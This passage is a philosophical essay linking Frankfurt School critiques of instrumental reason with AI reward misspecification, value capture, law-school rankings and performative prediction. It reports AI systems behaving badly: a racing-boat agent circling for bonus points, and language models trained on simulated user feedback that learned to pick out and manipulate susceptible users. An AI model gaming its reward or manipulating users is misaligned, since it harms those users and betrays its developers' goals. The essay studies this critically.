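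They answer partly that enlightened thinkers came to distrust anything that nobody could calculate or use. Market prices similarly make unlike things, such as a sack of coal and an evening of song, comparable by turning them into quantities. In science, too, each thing becomes an interchangeable specimen of its kind.

Horkheimer and Adorno's objection goes further than the complaint that a proxy leaves something out, because they object to treating the features as exchangeable at all. Even if the designers of a recommendation platform added every omitted feature to their proxy, the features would still trade against each other at some rate. The objection applies more strongly to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's utility function than to Neth's conditions, which don't require rates of exchange and allow some outcomes to be unranked.

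The chapter also connects knowledge with domination. Horkheimer and Adorno say that scientists know things to the extent that they can make them, much as a dictator knows people to the extent that he can manipulate them. They think that people who learn to treat nature as material to control end up treating workers, and then their own feelings, the same way.

Horkheimer and Adorno take their main illustration from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has himself tied to the mast, so that he can listen but cannot act. Everyone survives, but the rowers learn only that the song is dangerous, not that it is beautiful, and Odysseus has made sure that the beauty he hears can have no consequences for him. The plan fully achieves its objective but sacrifices the happiness that survival might have been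 for. It also harms the rowers and their master in different ways. They work under compulsion, while he, as Horkheimer and Adorno stress, gives up his part in the work and finally even his control over it.

The chapter argues that industrial society has the capacity to abolish poverty permanently, but that the social context prevents this by blinding people to the possibility. It denies that technology as such is at fault, though readers often take it for an attack on machines.

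### The argument in steps

Neither text sets its argument out as premises, but one reasonable reconstruction is this:

1. Modern institutions give authority to reasoning only when it establishes facts or finds means to given ends.
2. Reasoning of that kind cannot show that one ultimate end is better than another.
3. So something other than reason settles the ultimate ends of modern societies.
4. Economic and political power largely settles them, and also shapes what people want.
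5. More effective means serve whatever ends are in place, including the domination of some people by others.
6. Reasoning about ends is possible, and people who practised it would reject some of the ends they now serve.

A society, or a machine it builds, can therefore pursue its ends without error and still act unreasonably. Improving the means or stating the ends more exactly will not correct this.

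Premise 1 is false if it covers every institution, since parliaments and hospital ethics committees regularly argue about ends. A defender has to say that these arguments seldom decide much. That is an empirical claim, and Horkheimer supports it with examples from philosophy and everyday speech, not with a study of how institutions decide. Premise 4 is also empirical. If people formed their ends freely and with good information, it would matter less that nobody could prove those ends correct.

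Weber could accept premise 2, which is close to true by definition, but he and the critical theorists disagree about premise 6. On Horkheimer's reading, Weber recognised no form of reason that can discriminate between ends. If Weber is right, modern people have not neglected to examine their ends, because no such examination is possible. The charge therefore depends on premise 6, yet *Eclipse of Reason* does more to show what people lose without objective reason than to show that they could have it. Those losses do not establish premise 6, since a belief can be comforting and useful to democracy and still be false.

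### What a perfect objective would leave out

The charge only partly passes the structure test. *Eclipse of Reason* argues that nobody examined the target, so it does not describe a proxy drifting away from one. Horkheimer and Adorno come closer to the technical account. In their history, people seek freedom from fear by pursuing mastery of nature, and the pursuit ends up defeating that aim. They insist that the regression results from successful progress, not failed progress. This resembles proxy failure, but mastery was supposed to bring about freedom from fear, not to measure it, so a better measure would not have helped.

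The two accounts differ further on the target test. The formal models fix a ranking of outcomes before optimisation begins. Weber allows any number of rankings, and Horkheimer wants ends that are reasonable in themselves but does not list them. Horkheimer and Adorno refuse on principle to describe the right state of the world, and compare this refusal with the Jewish prohibition on uttering the name of God. They rely on *determinate negation*, working out in detail what is false in a particular idea or arrangement. Similarly, a person can show why a certain factory treats its workers unjustly without having a plan for a just economy. People can use such a standard to condemn outcomes, but not to specify which of the remaining ones a machine should pursue.

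The remedy test separates the accounts most clearly. A company might want people to spend more on its gambling app, and its developers might write a reward that exactly captures this wish and everything else the company wants. If the system learns the intended goal and finds no loopholes, the specification is correct by the definitions in alignment research, though the researchers may well dislike the result. The critical theorists' complaint still applies in full. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that if goals were stated completely, better optimisation would produce better results. This does not contradict the complaint, because they mean better by the principal's own goals.

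An alignment researcher could answer by broadening the true target to what people would want after examining their ends properly. A reward that reflects their unexamined wishes would then be misspecified, and the charge would become a special case of the technical problem. This is a fair use of the term "misspecification", but it depends on what counts as examining an end properly, and the formal models contain no account of how to do that. The answer also misses that Horkheimer and Adorno want people to reflect on what they are doing, which a machine would not achieve by supplying the right conclusions.

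### Whether learning from preferences meets the charge

Developers who learn a reward from human choices no longer have to write down the ends themselves. This has an advantage over objective reason, because nobody has to claim special insight into what is good. A critic who distrusts domination should worry about anyone who claims such insight, since other people would have no obvious way to check it.

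But preference learning also looks like subjective reason in a new form. The developers treat a preference as a fact to predict, and the system's task is to satisfy it. For Horkheimer, people's "so-called interests" are functions of economic forces, and he and Adorno write that the economic apparatus gives commodities the values that decide how people behave. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), their colleague Herbert Marcuse called some needs false because particular social interests impose them on people, who may still feel them sincerely and enjoy satisfying them. He thought that only the people concerned can finally say which needs are false, but that their answer counts only once they are free to give it. If he is right, even an honest and careful answer to a developer's question may report what an industry has taught someone to want.

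A student choosing between two chatbot replies might prefer a finished essay to a question that would help her write her own. Suppose a reward model learns that choice perfectly. Developers could ask her whether this is a good way to study, but her answer would give them one more preference to learn. She might later change her mind because a teacher gave her a good reason, or because an advertisement wore her down. If the data contain only her choices, the two cases look the same. The goal in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommendation system has the same weakness.

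Preference learning repeats the neglect of ends when developers treat people's choices as final. If they hold that "good" simply means satisfying preferences, no ultimate preference is open to criticism, and they have built the second premise of the argument into the system. They may instead treat preferences as *evidence* of what is good for people, in which case a preference can be mistaken and there is a reason to examine it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is compatible with both views, since it takes the principal's utility function as given, whatever its origin. Worley's proposal to stay uncommitted on whether moral facts exist allows for the view that preferences are evidence. Preference learning need not neglect ends if developers treat choices as testimony that people can revise for good reasons, but collecting more choices will not by itself change how developers treat them.

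Hayner (2025) argues in *Maschinendämmerung* that language models fulfil a prediction by Horkheimer and Adorno, who describe thought as an automatic process that imitates the machine, so that a machine can finally replace it. Language models do this, in his view, because they depend on existing data and can never get beyond what already exists.

This is too strong as a claim about ability, because training by reward can find behaviour that nobody demonstrated, such as the racing boat's endless circling for bonuses. It is more plausible as a claim about ends, because a system trained to predict people's past choices will tend to reproduce the ends behind them. The boat's end didn't change either, since its new behaviour was still a way to collect points.

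Hayner also quotes a 1964 radio talk in which Adorno granted that computers could have a humane purpose. They could relieve people of so much routine thinking that they would be free to pursue knowledge not already implicit in what they knew. By that standard, two identical systems could be judged in opposite ways, depending on what their users do with the time they save.

### Three objections

Jürgen Habermas, who led the next generation of Frankfurt critical theorists, thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had undercut themselves. *The Formation and Development of M. Horkheimer's Critical Theory* (Yamamoto, 2025) explains his objection that they criticise reason as a whole, but can do so only by using reason. Habermas calls this a *performative contradiction*, a claim that conflicts with the act of asserting it. He argued that another kind of reason survives, which he called *communicative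 reason* and which people use when they try to reach agreement by giving each other reasons, instead of merely trying to get their way.

The objection refutes the claim that all reasoning is instrumental, but not the first premise above, which concerns only the reasoning that institutions treat as authoritative. Readers dispute which of these Horkheimer and Adorno held, and there is evidence for both in their writing. They write "Enlightenment is totalitarian", but also that thought can recognise its own entanglement with power and so loosen it. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) relies on the book's preface, where they promise to prepare "a positive conception of enlightenment".

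Recent scholars have defended the book in other ways. Yamamoto accepts that in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* Horkheimer and Adorno gave up the trust in reason that had supported Horkheimer's earlier work, but argues that they criticised reason indirectly, through language. A critic who uses language still gives reasons, so this helps only if criticism in language involves more than calculation. The philosopher Henry Pickford makes that point. According to the introduction to the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), he finds that the standard objection relies on a narrow idea of reason as a logical calculator. In the same issue, Arvi Särkelä goes further and holds that a performative contradiction is sometimes the right way to show what nobody can say plainly. But if contradiction can be part of the method, a reader who finds one no longer knows whether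 the argument has failed.

Habermas's own alternative supports the charge better than these defences do, because it explains how people could examine ends, which the argument had not done. He proposes that they debate ends with each other under conditions in which reasons count for more than power. Someone who accepts this can drop the claim that the world has a rational order and still object that a company never opened its goals to such debate.

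In an online debate about fanaticism, a defender of the Enlightenment raises a different objection. The defender agrees that a modern society can keep its technical skill while losing its wisdom, but denies that Enlightenment reason is to blame, arguing that Nazi Germany rejected Enlightenment values from the start and kept the technology. The defender adds that barbarism is far older than modernity, and that liberal democracies today have less war and poverty than earlier societies. The proposed remedy is more openness to revising beliefs, along with the rule of law and universal rights.

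Alignment researchers make a similar separation when they say that almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Horkheimer could accept this separation and use it as evidence. If technical reason works equally well with or without humane values, it cannot protect people when someone powerful abandons those values. But he also needs the causal claim that trust in technical reason helped to weaken them. The texts assert this more than they demonstrate it, and the record of liberal democracies counts against any version of the claim in which modern reason must end in barbarism. Weber's remark that calculation and basic provision had recently coincided fairly well also favours the objector. These points make the neglect of ends look less disastrous, though they do not show that anyone has examined the ends of a prosperous and peaceful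 society.

The last objection is that the theory names no mechanism and predicts no particular failure. Gao and colleagues' formula gives the point at which further optimisation of a reward model stops helping. Horkheimer and Adorno say that any intellectual resistance to enlightenment strengthens it, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this claim.

Parts of the theory make more definite predictions. Weber's account implies that production will follow purchasing power, so the people with the least of it will go without. The reading of Odysseus suggests that people who hand all the work to others will lose the ability to direct it, which researchers could test among managers who rely on automated systems. But a person could accept both claims and reject the general thesis about reason.

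A defender may say that critical theory was never meant to predict. Yamamoto describes how Horkheimer, in the 1930s, contrasted it with theories that classify facts under timeless laws. A critical theory judges that things at present need not be as they are and that people can change them now. That aim is coherent, but an engineer can't use such a theory to predict which of two reward models will fail first. It does give a reason to ask, before training either model, whether the company should want what both would reward.

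Some recent versions of this charge are narrower and easier to check. Giannakakis, in *Relentless reason is our only weapon against the machines*, accepts that medicine and engineering depend on optimisation. He thinks it becomes dangerous when it turns into a "governing ideal" and people judge culture, thought and even human worth mainly by efficiency, scalability and predictability. He expects activities that need contemplation or ambiguity to start looking superfluous. A study of schools or publishers before and after they adopted such standards could test this.

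## How measures change the people and institutions they measure

Two sociologists have come close to a before-and-after study of this kind with their work on American law schools, which a news magazine began to rank regularly around 1990. They found that schools pursued the score much as Campbell would have predicted. They also found that some students had come to want the score itself. This is harder to describe as a badly chosen proxy, because what the students wanted had changed.

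### Why institutions turn to numbers

Horkheimer and Adorno traced calculation to a wish for mastery. The historian Theodore Porter gives a more ordinary explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Large organisations have to pass information between people who know little about each other's circumstances. A teacher's comments on an essay can cover its clarity, its originality and what the student should try next, but a stranger needs a lot of background to use them. A grade carries much less information, but a stranger can use it without that background.

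Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, takes an example from Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile river valley than in poor country. A king who gave each soldier one hide would have provided for them all roughly equally, whereas ten acres each might have left one man comfortable and another hungry. But only local people could judge how big a hide should be in a given place, while a distant official could check an acre.

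The acre is therefore a worse proxy for a living, but officials had good reasons to prefer it. They already had the better measure and gave it up for one they could administer, whereas the usual account of misspecification assumes that designers would use the better measure if they could find it. Porter does not conclude that quantification is always a mistake. He also argues that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust those officials, since a fixed rule looks less like favouritism than an expert's judgement.

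The political scientist James Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials can manage only what they can see from a distance, so they need the world in a standard form. He calls this quality *legibility*. In one of his examples, German foresters from the late eighteenth century on wanted revenue from timber, so they replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, whose yield they could read from a table. The first planting grew very well. Later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil fertile. The foresters had rebuilt the forest to suit their way of measuring it, and this happened without anyone gaming the measure, since trees can't respond to incentives.

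Ranking takes a further step, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call *commensuration*, or comparing different things on one common scale. It turns the difference in kind between a school that trains corporate lawyers and a school that serves a poor neighbourhood into a difference in amount, such as eleven places. Horkheimer and Adorno objected to this kind of conversion in general, but it has uses. Campaigners for equal pay, for instance, have needed a common scale to show that employers underpay the jobs that women mostly do.

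Other people reject the scale altogether. Espeland found that the Yavapai objected to putting any price on their land, which a planned federal dam in Arizona would have flooded. Adding the land to the calculation as a missing feature would not have resolved their objection.

Numbers reach everyday work largely through audit. Michael Power, who studies accounting, points out in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's systems for monitoring its work instead of inspecting the work itself. They cannot sit through every lecture at a university, so they check that the university has a system for checking its lectures, and staff spend time producing records for that system. Power describes two ways for this to go wrong. In *decoupling*, staff satisfy the auditors with paperwork and go on teaching as before, which wastes effort but doesn't change their idea of good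 teaching. In *colonisation*, the auditors' standards enter the teaching. Strathern's warning that audit endangers the life it audits is about colonisation.

### What a ranking did to American law schools

*U.S. News & World Report* ranks law schools by a single score that combines figures such as applicants' test scores, graduates' employment and each school's reputation. Espeland and Sauder's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) examines the effects of these rankings, drawing on observation, more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, and online discussions among law school applicants.

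As Nguyen summarises their account, applicants used to learn about a school by reading about its mission, talking to people or visiting. Some schools focused on legal research, some on corporate practice and some on serving their local community. Choosing between them made applicants ask what they wanted from a legal career. Once the magazine published its ranking, most applicants relied mainly on it. A school that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions and focused on the figures in the formula.

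In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) use *reactivity* for the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. One of the two mechanisms they identify is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine asks deans, professors, lawyers and judges to rate schools, but few know more than a handful well, so many rely on what they remember of earlier rankings. A school that placed slightly higher one year, perhaps by chance, can also attract stronger applicants the next year and so come to deserve its place.

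The other mechanism is commensuration. A single list directs everyone's attention to the same few characteristics and makes tiny differences in score look like differences in quality. A dean who once compared her school with others that shared its mission now sees which schools rank above it.

Espeland and Sauder sort the effects into three groups. Schools moved resources, for example by giving scholarships to applicants with high test scores instead of those who needed the money. They redefined jobs, so that admissions officers who had considered the whole applicant now focused on the class's median test score. They also gamed the formula. Some enrolled weaker applicants as part-time students, whose scores the magazine did not count at the time, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

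Interviews are limited evidence of cause. A dean may blame the magazine for changes that came from rising fees or a poor job market, and the study has no comparison group of unranked law schools. The evidence for gaming is the strongest, because it is hard to see why a school would steer weaker applicants into part-time study except to suit a ranking formula that left out part-time students. The claim that schools lost their distinctive missions depends more on people's memories.

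### Administrators who chased the ranking and students who wanted it

Nguyen finds two different changes in this study. He thinks perverse incentives could explain the schools' behaviour, since administrators had to work towards a high rank even if their own values stayed the same. Most of the students, however, seemed to care about the rank itself. They assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and used the list to define "best". Espeland and Sauder add that applicants came to treat the rankings as expressions of their own abilities.

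The administrators' case fits reward misspecification well. They wanted to provide a good legal education, the rank was a poor proxy for it, and the threat of losing applicants and donations pushed them to pursue the rank. If the magazine's formula were perfect, an administrator with these values could follow it without regret. Some deans have also acted on their own standards. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had long held first place, stopped supplying data to the magazine and complained that the formula devalued public-interest careers. Harvard and many others followed, although a school at the top risks less than most by leaving.

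The student's case does not fit. She once wanted to defend tenants and now wants to attend a school in the top ten. The ranking measures exactly what she now wants, so a bad measure has not misled her.

This is Nguyen's value capture, for which he gives three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. The agent's surroundings present some value in an explicit form, usually simplified, standardised or turned into a number.
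3. That explicit form, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long European holiday with friends. The couple refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because their fitness trackers showed they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

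The third condition excludes much ordinary measurement. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after working at a laptop may aim for a daily number of steps, because "feel less stiff" is hard to act on in a busy day. After a few months she asks whether she feels better, then keeps the target, changes it or drops it. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. It is not value capture, because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. Similarly, a future immigration lawyer can use the rankings to find a school with some influence and still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism better.

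*Application capture* is harder to notice because asking people what they value won't reveal it. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding. But she judges whether a particular article succeeded by its citations and the journal's rank, and she writes the next one to do well on both. She still describes her values in the same way, but these metrics now determine how she applies them.

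Nguyen thinks groups can undergo value capture too, so the difference between value capture and perverse incentives is not simply that one affects individuals and the other institutions. His examples include universities that pursue rank over a richer idea of education. He also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published a long report warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it. But national prestige is a kind of reward, so incentives may partly explain their behaviour.

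It is just as hard to tell whether the students have been captured, because employers also look at a school's rank, and an applicant with little other information may sensibly rely on it. A better test would be to offer applicants a lower-ranked school that is cheaper, in a city they prefer, and certain to lead to the same career. Only those who had come to value rank for its own sake would hesitate. The interviews suggest that many would, but do not measure how many.

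### Why people adopt a metric as a value

A dean can write reports in the language of rankings without believing in them, but Nguyen suggests several reasons why people come to believe in the measures they use. One draws on psychologists' finding that people more readily believe a statement that is easy to take in, for instance because it is familiar or printed in a clear typeface. Numbers are familiar to almost everyone, so he thinks they may gain trust in the same way. The experiments he cites concern typefaces and repetition, and the extension to metrics is his conjecture.

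A shared metric also makes a choice easy to justify. It can be hard to explain why a school felt right, but anyone understands "it was ranked ninth". Metrics offer some of the pleasure of games too. In a game, the goal is clear and players know how well they are doing. This is a relief from ordinary life, where people often can't tell whether they have achieved what they value.

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) centres on this comparison. *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (University of Utah, 2026) reports that he asks why scoring systems bring so much joy in games and "drain the life out of everything" in official rankings. Because scores can bring joy in games, value capture cannot simply mean that every clear score is harmful. The 2024 article suggests part of an answer by describing games as a momentary refuge. A chess player can want very badly to win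 and stop wanting it when the game ends, but a student's grade still matters when she looks for a job.

The book also extends the argument to machine learning. Institutions limit what data they collect, so systems trained on those data are likely to have the same limits. An algorithm that predicts student success, measured by graduation rate, leaves out curiosity and creativity. This objection is about omitted features of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, and it would hold even if no student's values had changed.

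### What people lose when they take their values ready-made

Many people buy a fitness tracker because they want it to change what they care about. If they choose this freely and it gets them walking, the harm is not obvious. Nguyen considers three possible harms. People may lose control over their own values, and that control may be good in itself. Very explicit values may be too crude to capture what matters. Values standardised by an institution may not fit a particular person. He develops only the third. He says that an earlier version of the paper relied on autonomy, but that he abandoned that version because of feminist work on how much even the most autonomous people get their values from others.

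Nguyen's argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value partly by trial. They adopt a goal, live with it for a while and notice whether they are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do. He was miserable and dreaded his climbing days. He then looked for elegant climbs, did them as delicately as he could, and came home restored. Other climbers thrive on the difficulty scale. Because people differ in this way, they need to be able to adjust their goals.

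Metrics make the adjustment difficult. A walker cannot change what her tracker counts as a step, and an applicant cannot change the magazine's formula. Nguyen compares adopting a metric to accepting a phone company's licence agreement, which a person must accept in full or reject. Choosing a metric freely and with good information doesn't make it fit the person any better, so the loss remains.

Nguyen argues that the qualities that make a metric useful to an institution also make it a poor personal value. Administrators need a measure that means the same thing everywhere and that no individual can alter. If each student could adjust the formula to suit her own hopes, the magazine could no longer use it to rank schools. On the remedy test, the better metrics an engineer might propose would not resolve Nguyen's complaint, which would disappear only if the measure stopped being a standard.

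Letting people write the standard themselves does not help much. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalised campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The professors needed targets that a changing group of representatives could track for years, so they agreed on 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. They left out creativity and variety of intellectual interests, which Nguyen wanted, because nobody could count them. Nguyen calls it *value swamping* when shared targets like these come to dominate members' own reasoning, which happens because of the group's size rather than an outside authority.

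The argument from fit is limited because it judges values by whether people flourish under them. Nguyen accepts that a captured person can be energetic and wholehearted, and mentions the capitalist who lives for money. If that person is thriving, the argument gives little reason to call the capture a loss. Nguyen would need to appeal to one of the two harms he set aside, or to evidence that such people would do better under values they had shaped themselves.

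The appeal to flourishing also brings his account closer to the technical one. An alignment researcher could say that the student's true target was always a good life, that her old and new values were both proxies for it, and that the new ones are a worse proxy. Value capture would then be a proxy failure in which the proxy is the person's own values. This is a fair translation of the argument from fit, but it makes the target something the student can discover only by living, so her present choices and opinions are not enough to specify it.

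### Which of these effects the technical categories cover

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories cover much of the law-school study. Moving weaker applicants into part-time places is an adversarial effect, because the school exploits the formula to get a high position while the magazine wants an informative list. The reputation survey is an example of their causal effects, since publishing the list changes the opinions the magazine collects the next year.

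In Steele's example, restricting the sale of wedding rings weakened a correlation, but publishing the survey's list can strengthen the correlation between rank and reputation, as reputations shift to match rank. Someone who tested for Goodhart effects by comparing the list with professional opinion would find a closer match than before. The relationship between rank and teaching quality may have weakened, but the magazine does not measure teaching quality.

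We need neither category to explain the scholarships. Schools really did recruit students with higher scores, and they paid for it with money that would otherwise have gone to poorer students. The measure omitted help for those students, and that help fell, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem.

None of this accounts for the applicants who came to want the rank, because each of the four categories compares a proxy with a goal and assumes the goal doesn't change. Two other lines of technical work at least partly drop that assumption.

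### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the outcomes they forecast. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper's framework lets the population change with the model, whereas standard machine learning treats it as fixed. Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the population as it behaves once the model is in use. The *performative risk* of θ is the model's average error on D(θ).

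A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor for the population it has produced, so retraining it on fresh data would change nothing. It is *performatively optimal* if its errors on the population it produces are no larger than any other model's errors would be on the population produced by that other model. The two can differ because stability compares all models on the current population, while optimality compares each model on the population it would produce.

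Developers often retrain a model whenever its data go out of date. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the population shifts for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change. The proof requires a smooth error function with a single lowest point. If people react more strongly, retraining may never settle.

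This describes the self-fulfilling part of the law-school study quite exactly. Suppose the magazine tries to predict reputations, everyone adopts its ranking, and next year's survey returns the same ranking. The ranking is now stable and accurate, but that does not show it was right in the first place, since a different ranking might have become just as accurate.

A further worry is that an optimal model may achieve its low error by making people easier to predict. If everyone wants what the list puts first, a forecast of their choices will seldom be wrong. This counts as success under the framework, because the developer's measure of error stays fixed while the population changes. The framework does not represent any change in the standard by which people should judge the resulting world.

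### Systems that shape the preferences they serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) address that standard directly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person's reward function, which describes what the person wants, as changing in response to what an AI system does. They argue that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people would not want.

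Suppose a video service can show a viewer either documentaries or clips of people quarrelling. At first, she would get 6 units of enjoyment from a month of documentaries and 4 from a month of clips. But a month of clips changes her tastes, and afterwards she gets 9 from clips and only 3 from documentaries. The system's reward each month is exactly her enjoyment, so the reward contains no error. Over ten months, the total reward is 60 (10 × 6) for showing only documentaries and 85 (4 + 9 × 9) for showing only clips.

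| Standard | Ten months of documentaries | Ten months of clips |
|---|---|---|
| What she feels at the time | 60 | 85 |
| Her original tastes | 60 | 40 |
| Her tastes after the first month of clips | 30 | 90 |

A system that maximises the total will choose clips. Judged by her original tastes, the viewer is then 20 worse off, but judged by her later tastes, she is 60 better off. We cannot calculate which tastes are the true target. The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. If it plans one month ahead, it chooses documentaries, which score 6 against 4 for clips. If it plans two months ahead, it chooses clips, which score 13 against 12 for documentaries. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that planning over a shorter period can reduce unwanted influence in some cases, but not all.

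They then compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious. If a cautious definition counted only original tastes, for example, a good music teacher would have done nothing for a pupil who arrived bored by jazz and left loving it.

Nguyen gives a similar example that suggests another standard. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he valued exactly what she did. Her influence left him able to keep changing the value for himself. By that standard, the viewer should still be able to notice that the clips bore her and do something about it. The totals in the table don't measure whether she can. This standard is a useful addition to the technical work, but it would be hard to turn into a reward.

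Experiments have given mixed results on whether real systems do this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated rather than real users and found that the models learned manipulative behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and treat the others normally.

In an experiment with consenting Facebook and Instagram users, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation. This result counts against the idea that ranked feeds easily change what people think, although three months is short and political attitudes may be harder to change than tastes in video.

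### Whether distortion is enough to condemn a proxy

Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort values, but doubts that this shows much, since every proxy leaves something out. He compares the burden of pursuing the true target directly, which takes time, thought and measurement, with the value people lose by pursuing the proxy. If the burden is greater than the lost value, they should use the proxy. An applicant who would otherwise spend a miserable year comparing law schools may be better off with the ranking.

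Nguyen accepts much of this. He says value capture is not always wrong, and he thinks precise shared targets are worth their drawbacks for vaccination or carbon emissions. He sees much less to gain from a common standard for fitness or family life. So far they disagree about the size of the benefits and drawbacks, which neither of them has measured.

But Nguyen has a better reply than insisting on the distortion. One remedy Neth discusses is to stop optimising when things get worse. He assumes that people have an overall sense of whether things are improving, even if they can't measure it. A department that counts papers can use this safeguard as long as its members still recognise dull work when they read it. Once they judge work by the count, they will see a rising count as improvement and have no reason to stop. Value capture is therefore a distortion that also prevents people from noticing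 the others.

The reply also explains why controlled use matters so much to Nguyen. The walker who checks after a few months whether she feels better can compare the two losses herself. A captured walker might make the same comparison, but she would count the benefits in steps.

The strength of the reply depends on how complete the capture is. Nguyen hated climbing by the difficulty scale, and he could tell from his dread that something was wrong while he was still trying to advance up it. In application capture, people also keep their old words for what they value, so a friend can ask the academic whether her most cited article taught anyone anything. The danger is greatest where capture is pleasant and everyone nearby shares it, because neither boredom nor an awkward question is likely to end it.

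### Adjusting people to fit the machine

*The message hidden within the pattern*, a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, applies value capture to AI alignment. It points out that machines and people can come to agree if developers make machines sensitive to the full range of human values, which is notoriously difficult, or if people's values become simple enough for machines to satisfy. The article calls the second case the *reverse alignment problem* and argues that it is already happening. Developers reduce rich values to proxies that a system can maximise, the results feed back into society, and people adopt the simplified values without noticing.

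Some alignment researchers had already raised part of this worry. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warns that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks may learn to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The reverse alignment argument is broader because it applies even when no algorithm is rewarded for changing people. People may adopt a machine-readable value because it is clear, shared and easy to justify, as the law students did.

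The claim that reverse alignment is already under way needs more support than the idea itself does. The article quotes the scholar Kate Crawford on techniques that reduce feelings to something "quantitative, detectable, and trackable", which is evidence that developers simplify emotions to measure them. Showing reverse alignment would also require evidence that people have begun to understand their own feelings in those simplified terms. The law-school study does find a change of that kind, but a magazine's formula caused it, without any machine learning.

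If the argument is right, the usual tests for misspecification will miss the problem. In Neth's example, a process that maximises only happiness drives beauty to zero, which is bad as long as people care about beauty. Suppose that after living with the process for some years, they care only about happiness. The process still produces the same world without beauty, but that world is now the best possible one by their own standard. Minimal Balance and Actual Balance, Neth's two conditions for proxy failure, no longer hold, and a researcher who compared the proxy with what people want would find no mismatch.

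## Four cases read through both accounts

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single process occurs wherever something pursues a goal through a stand-in. Its examples are schools, markets, machine learning, animal courtship and drug addiction. This is the boldest version of the view that gamed rankings and misbehaving machines are the same problem.

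### The proxy failure thesis

Their first example comes from Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. Later, when the corpses piled up, they paid anyone who brought in a tail. Soon people saw live rats without tails, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Others farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

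John and colleagues describe every case with the same four terms. A *regulator*, here the colonial government in Hanoi, has a *goal*, and it rewards or selects *agents* by a *proxy* for that goal. They think regulators can rarely avoid using proxies. The Hanoi officials could not count the living rats under the city or foresee everything residents would do for money, and they needed a single scale for setting payments.

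Killing a rat and handing in its tail serves both the proxy and the goal. Blocking a drain helps only the goal, and breeding rats helps only the proxy. A bounty on tails draws effort towards breeding, because actions that raise only the proxy are often easier. John and colleagues expect more complicated systems to offer more such actions, though they say nobody has rigorously tested this.

The agents don't have to be cunning, or even alive. On a video platform, the agents are the videos, which the company's software selects by how many clicks they get. In an addict's brain, they are rival habits that compete for dopamine, a chemical signal that the brain uses as a rough measure of value. A drug raises the signal without the benefit that normally comes with it. If this is right, a failure has the same structure whether the agents know what they are doing, like Campbell's police officers, or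 don't, like the racing boat.

John and colleagues claim that the pressure always exists, but not that it always determines the outcome. A company whose sales targets undermine its profits may go bankrupt, which limits how far the targets can drift. They expect failures to last longer in social institutions that face no such limit.

Neth took the term "proxy failure" from this article but uses it more strictly, for proxies whose pursuit eventually lowers true value. John and colleagues include any divergence between proxy and goal, even if the proxy still does some good, so they can find examples more easily.

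### What the commentators disputed

In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, Jakob Kapeller and three other social scientists object that many proxies are bad from the start. For example, scientific publishers make profits of 20 to 40 per cent, far above those in other industries, partly because researchers write and review articles for them unpaid. Those profits would be a misleading measure of good performance even without any feedback.

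John and colleagues accept this in their reply. They now distinguish *closed* proxy failure, where optimising the proxy makes it a worse guide, from *open* proxy failure, where the proxy is poor for some other reason. Relying more heavily on a proxy may help in an open failure, but it tends to make a closed one worse. The distinction narrows their original thesis to closed failure, so a scandal about a metric supports it only if the metric became a worse guide because people or machines pursued it.

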